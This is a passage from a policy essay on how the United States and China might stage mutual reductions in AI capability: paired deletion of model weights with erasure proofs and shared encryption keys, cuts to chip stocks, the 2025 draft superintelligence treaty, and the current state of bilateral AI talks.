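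Time limits matter because an open-ended pause amounts to a withdrawal. The Convention's rules for interim deadlines are a useful model. A state must request an extension at least 180 days ahead, explain why it needs one and show how it will meet the next deadline. An extension does not reduce the total due at the next deadline, so a late state has to catch up rather than shift the whole schedule. But the Convention set an absolute limit of fifteen years and had no rule for a state that exceeded it. An agreement should specify in advance what happens after the last extension runs out.

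### Who decides

Members of the Convention disagreed about who could declare a state in breach. According to the 2014 article on missed deadlines, some developing countries wanted an international body to decide, while the United States wanted to leave the decision to each state. The final text was a compromise that lawyers can read either way. In Syria's case, inspectors reported the facts and the members voted on the response. This worked because 87 countries could outvote 15. Under an agreement between only two rivals, a vote would not settle the question because a joint committee would split evenly.

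Two rivals could therefore separate the decision to pause from the finding of fact. Either could start a short pause on its own judgment, since no government will destroy its weapons while it believes it is being cheated. To extend the pause past its time limit, it would need a neutral technical body to confirm the problem. If that body could not reach a conclusion, payments already earned and other reversible obligations would go ahead. Irreversible steps would stay suspended, because a state could still take them later but could not undo one it took on a false assurance.

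### Pretexts

A right to pause gives a government an excuse to stop whenever it wants. A new president who dislikes the agreement could claim to doubt the rival's declaration, demand access that the rival is certain to refuse, and blame the rival for the breakdown. No inspection can fully dispel such doubts, because a hidden reserve is always possible. North Korea saw the American demand for a verification protocol as this kind of excuse, and Washington could say much the same of North Korea's complaints about late fuel deliveries.

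Removing the right would not keep such a government in the agreement, because it could withdraw from the treaty or simply stop. But an honest government with real doubts would have to choose between continuing blindly and leaving altogether. Many governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

The rules can make pretexts for pausing less useful. A state would have to put its doubt in writing, with evidence, before either side began the next step. It could not wait until its rival had destroyed a share and then raise a doubt, unless inspectors had reported that the rival's share was incomplete. It would keep admitting inspectors during the pause. If its own payments were in escrow, they would stop too. A government acting in bad faith would then gain a delay of perhaps 90 days, after which a neutral body would report that its doubt was unfounded.

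These rules do more to preserve the other side's weapons than to save the agreement. If a government has decided to leave, a well-designed pause ensures that the two sides are roughly level when it does, apart from anything the inspectors have missed.

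## Deleting AI model weights in pairs

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months and produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can run the model. Suppose the United States and China each had models that both governments considered too dangerous to keep, and agreed to delete them in pairs.

No one appears to have published a worked plan for such an exchange, so the three sequences compared here are illustrations. The closest is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban new training runs above a set size but leave existing models in use. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting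 incidents, with no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### Why a model cannot be cut step by step

States A and B limited their exposure by destroying a tenth of their weapons at a time. But a state that deletes nine of its ten copies of a model gives up nothing, because it can duplicate the tenth within the hour. It loses the model only when it deletes the last copy. Deletion is therefore a single exchange, and neither state can withhold later steps if the other fails to reciprocate.

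A state might instead reduce what a model can do through *unlearning*, in which engineers train a finished model to lose its knowledge of one field, such as making pathogens. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that this needs one to five more years of work. They consider current techniques insufficient and warn that the problem may be intractable for advanced models. Even if unlearning worked, a state could keep a copy of the original weights.

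Weights are also much easier to hide than weapons. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a coin purse. Training also routinely leaves copies in many places, because many chips hold the weights at once and the system keeps saving checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model.

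Even an honest state may fail to delete every copy of a model's weights. If a project left 1,000 copies and checkpoints, and its engineers had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and wiping each one, the chance that none survived would be only 37 per cent.

No government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that anyone can download models such as DeepSeek-v4 or gpt-oss, often through channels that nobody can monitor. China bans Hugging Face, the West's largest site for such models, yet 41 per cent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using published models. Their draft treaty instead caps the computation anyone may use to train these models further, at a tenth of what it allows for a new model. It would therefore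 make sense for an agreement on deletion to cover only models whose weights have stayed private.

### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors could use a *proof of secure erasure* to confirm that a particular machine no longer holds the weights. A verifier has the device overwrite its memory and return evidence that it has done so. In the simplest version, the verifier sends random data as large as the memory and asks for it back. A device that secretly kept a terabyte of weights would have no room for the last terabyte of random data, so it could not return all the data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure as requiring that, at some moment during the exchange, the device hold exactly the verifier's data, and that this data be as large as all the device's writable memory.

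Later designs reduce the data exchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes one from 2010 in which the device returns only a short code. The device computes the code from all the data it received, using the last bits to arrive as a key, so it has to store everything before it can start. In other designs, the verifier sends a short random number and the device generates the filler itself. One of these takes time that grows with the square of the memory size, and another can certify only 1/32 of the memory.

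A proof must cover nearly all of a data centre's storage to rule out a hidden copy of a model's weights, because the weights take up so little of it. If a data centre has 100,000 terabytes of storage, a proof that covers 90 per cent leaves room for 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. To rule out a single copy, the proof would have to cover more than 99.999 per cent. Filling the storage with random data over a link carrying a terabit per second would take about nine days.

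Nobody has shown that these proofs work at such a scale. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, less than a two-millionth of a terabyte. The protocols are meant to clear malicious software from cheap devices, and they are not designed to prevent someone from later recovering traces of old data from the hardware. Inspectors checking that weights had been deleted would probably also want to see the drives shredded.

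A device can also cheat by passing the work to another computer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that this easily defeats the proofs, so most earlier designs assumed the device was cut off from outside help. Their own protocols need only assume that outside communication is slow. The verifier times the replies, and a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the question cannot have come from more than 150 metres away. But a data centre has thousands of other machines within 150 metres, so inspectors would have to treat the whole building as one device.

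Inspectors might also confirm that a given cluster no longer runs the model. *If you can't trust then verify* outlines a scheme in which one computer records a fingerprint of every output file, and a second re-runs a small sample in a secure enclosure to see whether the declared inputs give the same result. If the second computer checks one response in a thousand, and the operator secretly answers 1,000 requests with the banned model, the chance of catching at least one is 63 per cent. At 5,000 requests it is above 99 per cent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

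Neither method can establish that no other copy exists. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Inspectors would be so unlikely to find a hidden drive that a clean report would hardly lower A's suspicion of B.

### Wiping both models at once

In the most direct sequence, the two governments delete one model each at the same moment, with each other's inspectors watching.

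| Step | Exposure if the other side stops there |
|---|---|
| Each names its model, hands over a fingerprint of the weights and lists every site that stores them | The rival's spies know where to look |
| Both stop running the models, and inspectors seal the sites | A few days of lost use, since either can restart |
| Both wipe every site except one | None, unless an accident destroys the last copy |
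| Both bring their last copies to a neutral place, where inspectors check them | Days of lost use, and a risk of theft |
| Both shred the last copies in the same room | The whole value of the model until the owner can retrain it |

Because one copy preserves the whole model, each side can wipe nineteen sites out of twenty at its own pace without falling behind. The dangerous moment then involves two small drives instead of dozens of data centres, so the two governments can arrange a physical swap like the exchange of Abel and Powers on the bridge near Berlin. If either delegation hesitates, both take their drives home.

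The inspectors first have to check that each drive holds the right model. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties in evaluating a rival's AI. A digital fingerprint shows only that the file matches the one declared, and a government could have declared an inferior model. Inspectors could guard against this by running the model on a secure machine and comparing its answers with those the company's public service gave to the same questions before the talks began. The drives should stay encrypted except during this test, because a rival that stole the weights would gain a model.

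Deleting weights in pairs removes much of the fear of going first, because neither side can openly default in the final step. It does not reduce the temptation to keep a secret copy.

### Deleting the oldest models first

A second way to recover small steps is to delete whole models one at a time, starting with the oldest. Suppose each country has four generations of private models, the fourth being the newest, and deletes one generation a year. The table shows the best model each side has left at each stage if one side complies and the other stops. It also shows the results if the newest models are deleted first.

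| Stage at which the rival stops | Oldest first: complying side / rival | Newest first: complying side / rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4th / 4th | 3rd / 4th |
| 2 | 4th / 4th | 2nd / 3rd |
| 3 | 4th / 4th | 1st / 2nd |
| 4 | none / 4th | none / 1st |

Deleting the oldest models first exposes neither side to much risk for three years, because a newer model can generally do what an older one did. The owner loses some products built on the old model but little capability. In the fourth year, each side faces the same problem as in a single exchange. The first three years test the inspectors and the wiping procedures, as the first 1 per cent did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they give little evidence of what either government will do with its best model, like the low-stakes rounds before the sudden jump in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

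The early steps could also be uneven. Chinese companies have typically published their weights, so many of China's older models can no longer be fully deleted, and China would give up nothing by removing them from its own servers. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. If it does, deleting its newest models would give up the most.

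If both sides delete their newest models first, a side that openly defaults at any stage gets at most one generation ahead, so this order comes closer to the ten-step plan. But it protects much less well against a secret default. A rival that hides its fourth-generation model in the first year is one generation ahead that year, two ahead a year later, and by the end is the only side with a private model. The two governments could rehearse on one old model and then work down from the newest, but only if they thought they could detect a hidden copy early.

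### Locking the weights under a shared key

A third sequence lets both sides stop using their models before losing them. Each government encrypts its weights, which makes the file useless without a key, and divides the key among itself, its rival and a third party. The three hold the pieces for, say, a year and then destroy them.

A key is a random number, commonly 256 bits long, so it fits on a slip of paper. It can be split into three pieces that satisfy

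K = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Any two of the pieces reveal nothing about K, because the third could turn them into any number at all. The owner should not create K itself, since it could keep a copy. Instead, each party can make its own key and encrypt the file in turn. The owner goes first, so the others never see the weights, and opening the file takes all three keys.

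This version could fail if the United States caught China with a secret copy. The United States would want its own model back, but China could refuse to supply its piece of the key. The parties could avoid this by splitting the key so that any two pieces open the file. One method treats the key as the point where a line crosses an axis and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two points are enough to find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it.

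| Stage | Exposure if all three pieces are needed | Exposure if any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both files encrypted, originals still in place | None | None |
| Originals wiped, pieces held for a year | The rival can block recovery for good | Hours or days, if the third party cooperates |
| Pieces destroyed | Time to retrain | Time to retrain |

The United States and the third party would together have two pieces, enough to restore the American model without Chinese consent, so China would have to trust the third party not to do this without good reason. The person or machine that draws the line also knows the key. Some AI chips have protected areas that run only code both sides have approved and reveal the data to neither. Scher and Thiergart think these areas could help with checks on models but may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

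If all three pieces are needed to decrypt a file, China can make the encrypted American file permanently unreadable at the end by destroying its own piece, and it needs no inspector to confirm this. The United States can do the same to the Chinese file. If any two pieces are enough, each government has to trust that the third party has destroyed its piece, and a 256-bit number is even easier to copy than a model.

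This sequence adds a year in custody, during which inspectors can search for undeclared copies, interview engineers and follow up tips while each side can still recover its model. In the other two sequences, they would be searching after weights had been deleted.

### If another copy exists

All three sequences assume that no other copy exists. If B has kept one, simultaneous wiping leaves A with no weights. Deleting the oldest models first postpones that outcome until the last stage. Shared keys let A recover its weights only if it discovers B's copy during the custody period and the third party agrees to help.

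Deletion makes a model harder to use on a large scale, even if a government keeps a hidden copy. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, without monitoring. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a government could run a hidden one-terabyte model on 16 of them with some room to spare. But serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to do research, would take a large data centre, which inspectors can watch. Two governments that mainly fear mass use of a model could therefore gain a good deal from deletion even if both kept hidden copies. But if they fear that the model could design a weapon, one hidden copy might be enough to do the harm.

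A secret copy also becomes harder to hide as more people use it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective. A drive hidden in a safe would escape both for years, but would be of little use until someone took it out.

Deletion would probably be easier to verify for models that do not exist yet. Inspectors could keep a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre from the first day of training, so they would not have to search for stray copies. Scher and Thiergart regard strong security of this kind as a promising way to monitor every copy of a model. They also propose limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips, to stop the chips from joining a larger training run. The same limit would slow theft of the weights, since a terabyte takes about three months to transfer at one megabit per second.

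Barnett doubts that even this would be enough. Someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider because the developer has physical access to the hardware. Copies might also have been moved elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

### How soon a deleted model could return

Even if both governments delete every copy, each can still train a replacement, and this takes less computing power every year as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a model took 90 days to train on a given set of chips, an equally capable one would take 30 days a year later at the slow end of that range and a day and a half at the fast end. These figures leave out the time to prepare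 data and test the result, and the wide range shows how uncertain the estimates are. But even at the slowest rate, training would take ten days after two years.

A state could retrain a deleted model faster if its engineers had kept the training data, the code and a checkpoint saved nine tenths of the way through the run, because they would have to repeat only the last tenth. A deletion agreement should therefore cover checkpoints as well as finished weights, though it could hardly cover what the engineers remember.

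A government could also replace some of the capability it lost without training a new model. Loke and Casper write that open models have consistently lagged a few months behind the best private ones. If that continues, a state that deleted its leading model could download something comparable within the year. It would then lose little by the deletion and do little to reassure its rival.

Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so if the United States and China each deleted a model, the United States could probably retrain its own sooner. China would therefore have reason to refuse to delete models one for one unless the agreement also limited the chips available for retraining.

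## Cutting computing power in the United States and China

States can give up AI chips in steps much more easily than model weights. Nobody can copy a chip, so a state that scraps a tenth of its chips has a tenth less computing power, and two governments can split a reduction into as many instalments as they like. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

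Inspectors could also count most new chips where they are made. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print them.

An agreement still needs a unit that covers both old and new chips. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. This unit ignores memory and the links between chips. *AI chips*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6 times. If a treaty counted only speed, a state could gain capability without breaking any rule by replacing its old chips with equally fast ones that have more memory. Negotiators might therefore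 need to limit memory as well.

### How much each country has

Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. These figures imply about 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China.

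A separate estimate gives a similar figure for China. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by chipbriefing in *Weekly*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000, which brings the total to about 1.8 million.

The totals are already out of date because both stocks are growing quickly. The ratio of about seven to one should stay accurate for longer, but it is based on where the chips are rather than who uses them, and Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries.

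### Who would give up what first

Suppose the two governments agree to reduce China's stock from 2 million H100-equivalents to 400,000 in four stages. The table shows both countries' stocks, in millions, under each of the three rules for dividing cuts that the weapons treaties suggested. The American stock is listed first, and the figures assume that neither side adds chips.

| Rule | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
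|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages (20% of the starting stock per stage) | 14.4 / 2.0 | 11.5 / 1.6 | 8.6 / 1.2 | 5.8 / 0.8 | 2.9 / 0.4 |
| Equal numbers (0.4 million each per stage) | 14.4 / 2.0 | 14.0 / 1.6 | 13.6 / 1.2 | 13.2 / 0.8 | 12.8 / 0.4 |
| Common ceiling (10, 6, 2, then 0.4 million) | 14.4 / 2.0 | 10 / 2.0 | 6 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Equal numbers would increase the American lead from seven to one to 32 to one, so China would have no reason to sign.

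If both countries cut by equal percentages, the United States scraps about seven chips for every Chinese one and keeps its lead of about seven to one. Even if China cheated from the first day and kept all 2 million of its chips, the United States would finish with 2.9 million. American negotiators could therefore accept this rule without trusting China much. China would carry more of the risk, because if the United States stopped after the first stage and China completed the second, the ratio would rise to nearly ten to one.

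A common ceiling reverses this. The United States would scrap 12.4 million chips, 86 per cent of its stock, before China scrapped any, whereas under the INF Treaty both sides cut from the start. The United States would face the main danger at the last stage, when a Chinese default would leave China with five times as many chips as the United States.

The two governments might settle on a fixed ratio between these extremes, such as three to one. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set a fixed ratio for battleships, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty system in the 1930s.

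### Undeclared chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so many of the chips there arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures on Chinese computing as lower bounds because little information is public.

Suppose China hid all its smuggled chips and declared the other 1.16 million. The table shows what it would really have after four stages.

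| Smuggled chips | China's real stock after equal percentages (US: 2.9 million) | China's real stock after the common ceiling (US: 0.4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 0.5 million | 0.7 million |
| 660,000 | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |
| 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 2.0 million |

If both countries cut by the same percentage, the United States stays ahead even at the highest estimate of China's hidden chips. Under the ceiling, China would have between 1.7 and 5 times as many chips as the United States. The ceiling treats China most generously, and it is also the rule that hidden chips undermine most. The United States could not safely accept a low ceiling until inspectors had accounted for the hidden chips.

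Inspectors could compare one country's import records with another's export records, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

A reserve of chips is also harder to hide than a copy of a deleted model, which can be kept on a single drive. To keep 660,000 chips in groups of fewer than 1,000, a state would need more than 660 sites, each with its own power supply and staff. If inspectors had only a 1 per cent chance of discovering any one site, they would almost certainly find at least one.

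China might hesitate to declare smuggled chips if the United States could use the declaration to prosecute the suppliers. The agreement could include a promise that nobody will face charges or lose chips because of a baseline declaration. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

### Production makes good the cuts

Missile factories can close, but the chip industry is still growing fast. If a state's stock doubles every T months, it makes good a cut of share c in

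T × log₂(1 / (1 − c)) months.

A state whose computing power doubles every ten months would recover from a 20 per cent cut in about 3.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if that continues, the stock's growth should approach the same rate. Chinese companies' stock grew more slowly still, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

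| Growth rate | Doubling time | 20% cut made good in | 50% cut | 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock in 2025 | 7.6 months | 2.4 months | 7.6 months | 18 months |
| World chip sales since 2024 | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 9.1 months | 21 months |
| Chinese companies, 2024–25 | 10.7 months | 3.4 months | 10.7 months | 25 months |

Scrapping chips is easy to reverse while the factories keep running. A state that scrapped a fifth of its chips would replace them within a few months, so the cut would do little to reassure its rival. If an agreement counted destroyed chips, as the INF Treaty counted destroyed missiles, both states' stocks could still grow for years. An agreement should instead limit the chips each side holds, so that a state can install a new chip only when it retires an old one.

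Limiting production would make the cuts last longer. If chip factories made only enough each year to replace a fifth of the existing stock, a state that had scrapped a fifth of its chips would need at least a year to rebuild, even if none of its other chips wore out.

After equal cuts, the United States would also rebuild much faster than China if it could still buy chips from Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China would therefore gain more from a limit on production than from the destruction of existing chips, and the United States would give up more by agreeing to such a limit.

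If total computing power has tripled each year, chips more than two years old provide only a ninth of it. Both sides could scrap these chips first, which would test the inspectors and the shredding while each side lost little computing power.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed text to build on is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member states would keep most of their chips but could use them only under supervision.

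The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a facility that the owner has declared and inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

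A council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run the inspections. The council could act only if both members agreed, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the computing speeds Scher and colleagues assume. At those speeds, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden group of 1,000 chips, one two-thousandth of China's stock, would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ in about 12 days.

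A government that seized one of its own monitored data centres could move even faster. With 100,000 chips, it could carry out a run a hundred times above the limit in the same 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips stay in place, such a breakout might happen too quickly for others to prevent. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if members scrapped their chips and closed the supply chain. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI services, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout.

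Cutting the stock of chips without closing the factories falls between these two choices. An 80 per cent cut would make a forbidden run take five times as long if a state used all its remaining chips, but a run that now takes 12 days would still take only two months. Reductions on that scale mainly limit how widely a country can use AI. To gain years of warning, the two governments would have to limit production as well.

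A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its clusters or disable them. It would leave with fewer chips than it had when it joined, whereas Finland was free to make mines again after leaving the Ottawa Convention. But a government that had decided to build a forbidden model would be unlikely to disable its chips first. The clause would mainly give the other members an agreed reason to act, and they would know which buildings to target.

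### How quickly to bring the chips in

Under Article V of the draft, each member has 120 days to find all its clusters, list them in a register and move them into declared facilities. The register gives each cluster's location, number and type of chips, and serial numbers where available. Members update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so a state can't account for missing chips by claiming they failed.

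Telling a rival where the chips are is the first irreversible step in this agreement, even though neither side has given up a chip at that point. The rival would still know the locations if the agreement ended, and could use them to plan a cyberattack or an air strike. Moving the chips into a monitored building, by contrast, is easy to reverse.

Scher and colleagues also describe a tiered timetable, in which members declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 chips within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. This order suits two governments that distrust each other. Each probably knows most of the other's largest sites already, so the first lists would reveal little and would let each side check the other's honesty before disclosing its own smaller sites. However, as Scher and colleagues recognise, owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide chips. The two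 governments could reduce this risk by freezing all sales and movements of chips on the first day.

The draft's Appendix C sets out hypothetical stages for adopting the agreement, from confidence-building and transparency measures to the full text. Scher and colleagues argue that past arms control developed in stages and that governments could begin now, before they are willing to accept strict limits.

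Combining the tiered timetable with cuts gives a possible sequence.

| Step | What each side gives up | How soon it could take this back |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites above 100,000 chips by day 10, and above 10,000 by day 40 | Secrecy, mostly about sites the rival knows | Never |
| Declare and consolidate every group above 16 chips by day 120 | Secrecy about the remaining sites | Never, though it could move the chips within weeks |
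| Cap total holdings and new production | Growth | Months, once factories increase output |
| Switch off a fifth of the chips under seal | The use of those chips | Hours or days |
| Scrap the sealed chips, oldest first | The chips | A year or more while the cap holds |

The two sides can then repeat the last two steps. Sealing the chips before scrapping them gives each side a reversible stage in which to check the other's work. The United States could seal its share first, since it could turn the chips back on if China did not follow. The cap has to come before the scrapping, or new chips would soon replace the old ones. Each side would also be less tempted to cheat at the last step than in a plan that ends at zero, because both would still have chips that they could switch back on or refuse to switch off.

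### Shut-off switches and renewable licences

In the weapons examples, the injured side could only stop destroying its own weapons. With chips, it might be able to do more. Scher and colleagues' Article VII lists remote deactivation among the possible methods of verification, so that the council could disable a member's chips if it couldn't verify compliance. But the council acts only when both the United States and China agree, so as drafted, the two countries for which remote deactivation matters most could each block its use on their own chips.

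Each government could instead give the other a switch that turns off its own declared chips. This would deter cheating, because the cheater could lose the use of those chips at once. But in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, each side might fear that the other was about to use its switch first. A switch that stopped both countries' chips would remove the advantage of going first, but the United States would lose seven times as much computing power as China, and China could use the threat to get its way in other disputes.

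A licence that both governments must keep renewing is safer. Each chip would stop running when its licence expired. Suppose a licence lasts 100 days and a tenth of each side's chips come up for renewal every ten days. If China fell 7 per cent behind on its cuts, the United States could refuse to renew licences for 7 per cent of Chinese chips and restore them when China caught up. Refusing all renewals would take 100 days to stop every chip, which would leave time to talk. Neither side could identify a last step, since there would always be another renewal to withhold.

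Both devices need chips whose security a determined government can't break. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such security would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024. They hope engineers could then refit existing chips within one or two years, provided inspectors already know where the chips are. Switches and licences would thus come late in a sequence, after consolidation.

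Neither device affects undeclared chips. If China had a large hidden reserve, it could let its licences lapse and lose less than it appeared to. China would also have to trust a lock inside chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust one in Huawei's chips.

### Putting chips in third countries

The two governments could also put some of their chips in a third country, as Iran did with its uranium in 2015. The host country can stop a data centre by cutting its electricity, which requires no special chip and is easy to check. The owner could keep using the chips over a network while it complied, so it would lose much less than if it scrapped them.

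Few countries could host chips on this scale. At 700 watts each, 2 million H100s would use 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. The host could also use the chips itself or come under pressure from one side. It would make sense for each side to start with a small share, perhaps 5 per cent, in a country that both accept.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. Washington would have to make an exception for chips under joint inspection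 before any of these countries could host them.

### Whether the honest side would lose

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the countries that kept their word were worse off in two earlier cases. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other signatories had planned their navies around the treaty limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built one of the largest programmes in history. The institute sees the same danger in AI because a lawful research programme looks just like an unlawful one, and because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

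This is a good objection to an agreement on research or on weights. Chips are the closest thing AI has to warship tonnage, and counting them does not require judging what a researcher intends. The biological weapons ban also had no inspections, so it shows the danger of signing without them. Japan's exit from the naval treaties is a better parallel, because a state could leave a chip agreement just as openly. The other members would then need to be able to make chips again, which is a reason to keep factories open under inspection.

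The objection still has force because outsiders cannot yet count China's chips well enough to enforce a low ceiling. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest. How much an honest United States would lose depends on the rule it accepted. If the rule required equal percentage cuts and limited new production, the United States would still have more chips than China, even if China had cheated throughout. Algorithms are harder to control, and a country that secretly kept improving its training methods could do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues' draft also bans such research and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

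### Whether each country should act alone

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Sheehan considers binding agreements with real force probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks of AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and learn about each other's precautions. He argues that this does not require trust, because experts can often tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

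Measures of this kind need no sequencing, because neither side is exposed if the other does nothing. This also limits what they can achieve. A government will test its own models for the ability to design a pathogen whether or not its rival does, but it would scrap a fifth of its chips only if its rival also made cuts. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and accepts that his approach might not be enough. Such exchanges would fit the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, which also begins with transparency.

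Sheehan also warns against letting China offer more safety in return for looser US controls on chip exports, since a government that takes precautions only as a concession will carry them out badly. This is sound advice for talks about testing, but an agreement to cut computing power could hardly avoid the subject of export controls, because they are one of the main reasons China has so few chips. China would probably ask why it should scrap any while the United States still refused to sell it more.

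### What a lone American pause would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They conclude that a halt has to include every country. Opponents of restraint could use the same figure to argue that any American first move would only waste the country's lead.

But a six-month lead also limits how long the United States could pause alone. A one-month pause would use up about a sixth of the lead, and the United States could end it at any time, so by Osgood's standards it would be a fairly safe opening step. Continuing for a year without a response, as Gorbachev did with his test moratorium, would use up the whole lead. The six-month estimate is rough, and it concerns catching up with existing American models. A Chinese company that caught up would still have far less computing power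 for moving ahead.

Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between only the United States and China to be overtaken too, probably within a couple of years. Other countries hold about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If the United States and China each cut their compute by 80 per cent, they would have 3.3 million between them, less than the other countries combined. They could make the first cut or two alone, but for deeper cuts they would need the other main holders to join.

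### Where the talks stand

The two governments are still far from discussing cuts. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. At their September summit in Washington, they set a date for it and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that it would meet by November. China's State Council called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Both official texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe exchanges of views on risks and benefits but don't mention limits or inspections.

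On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

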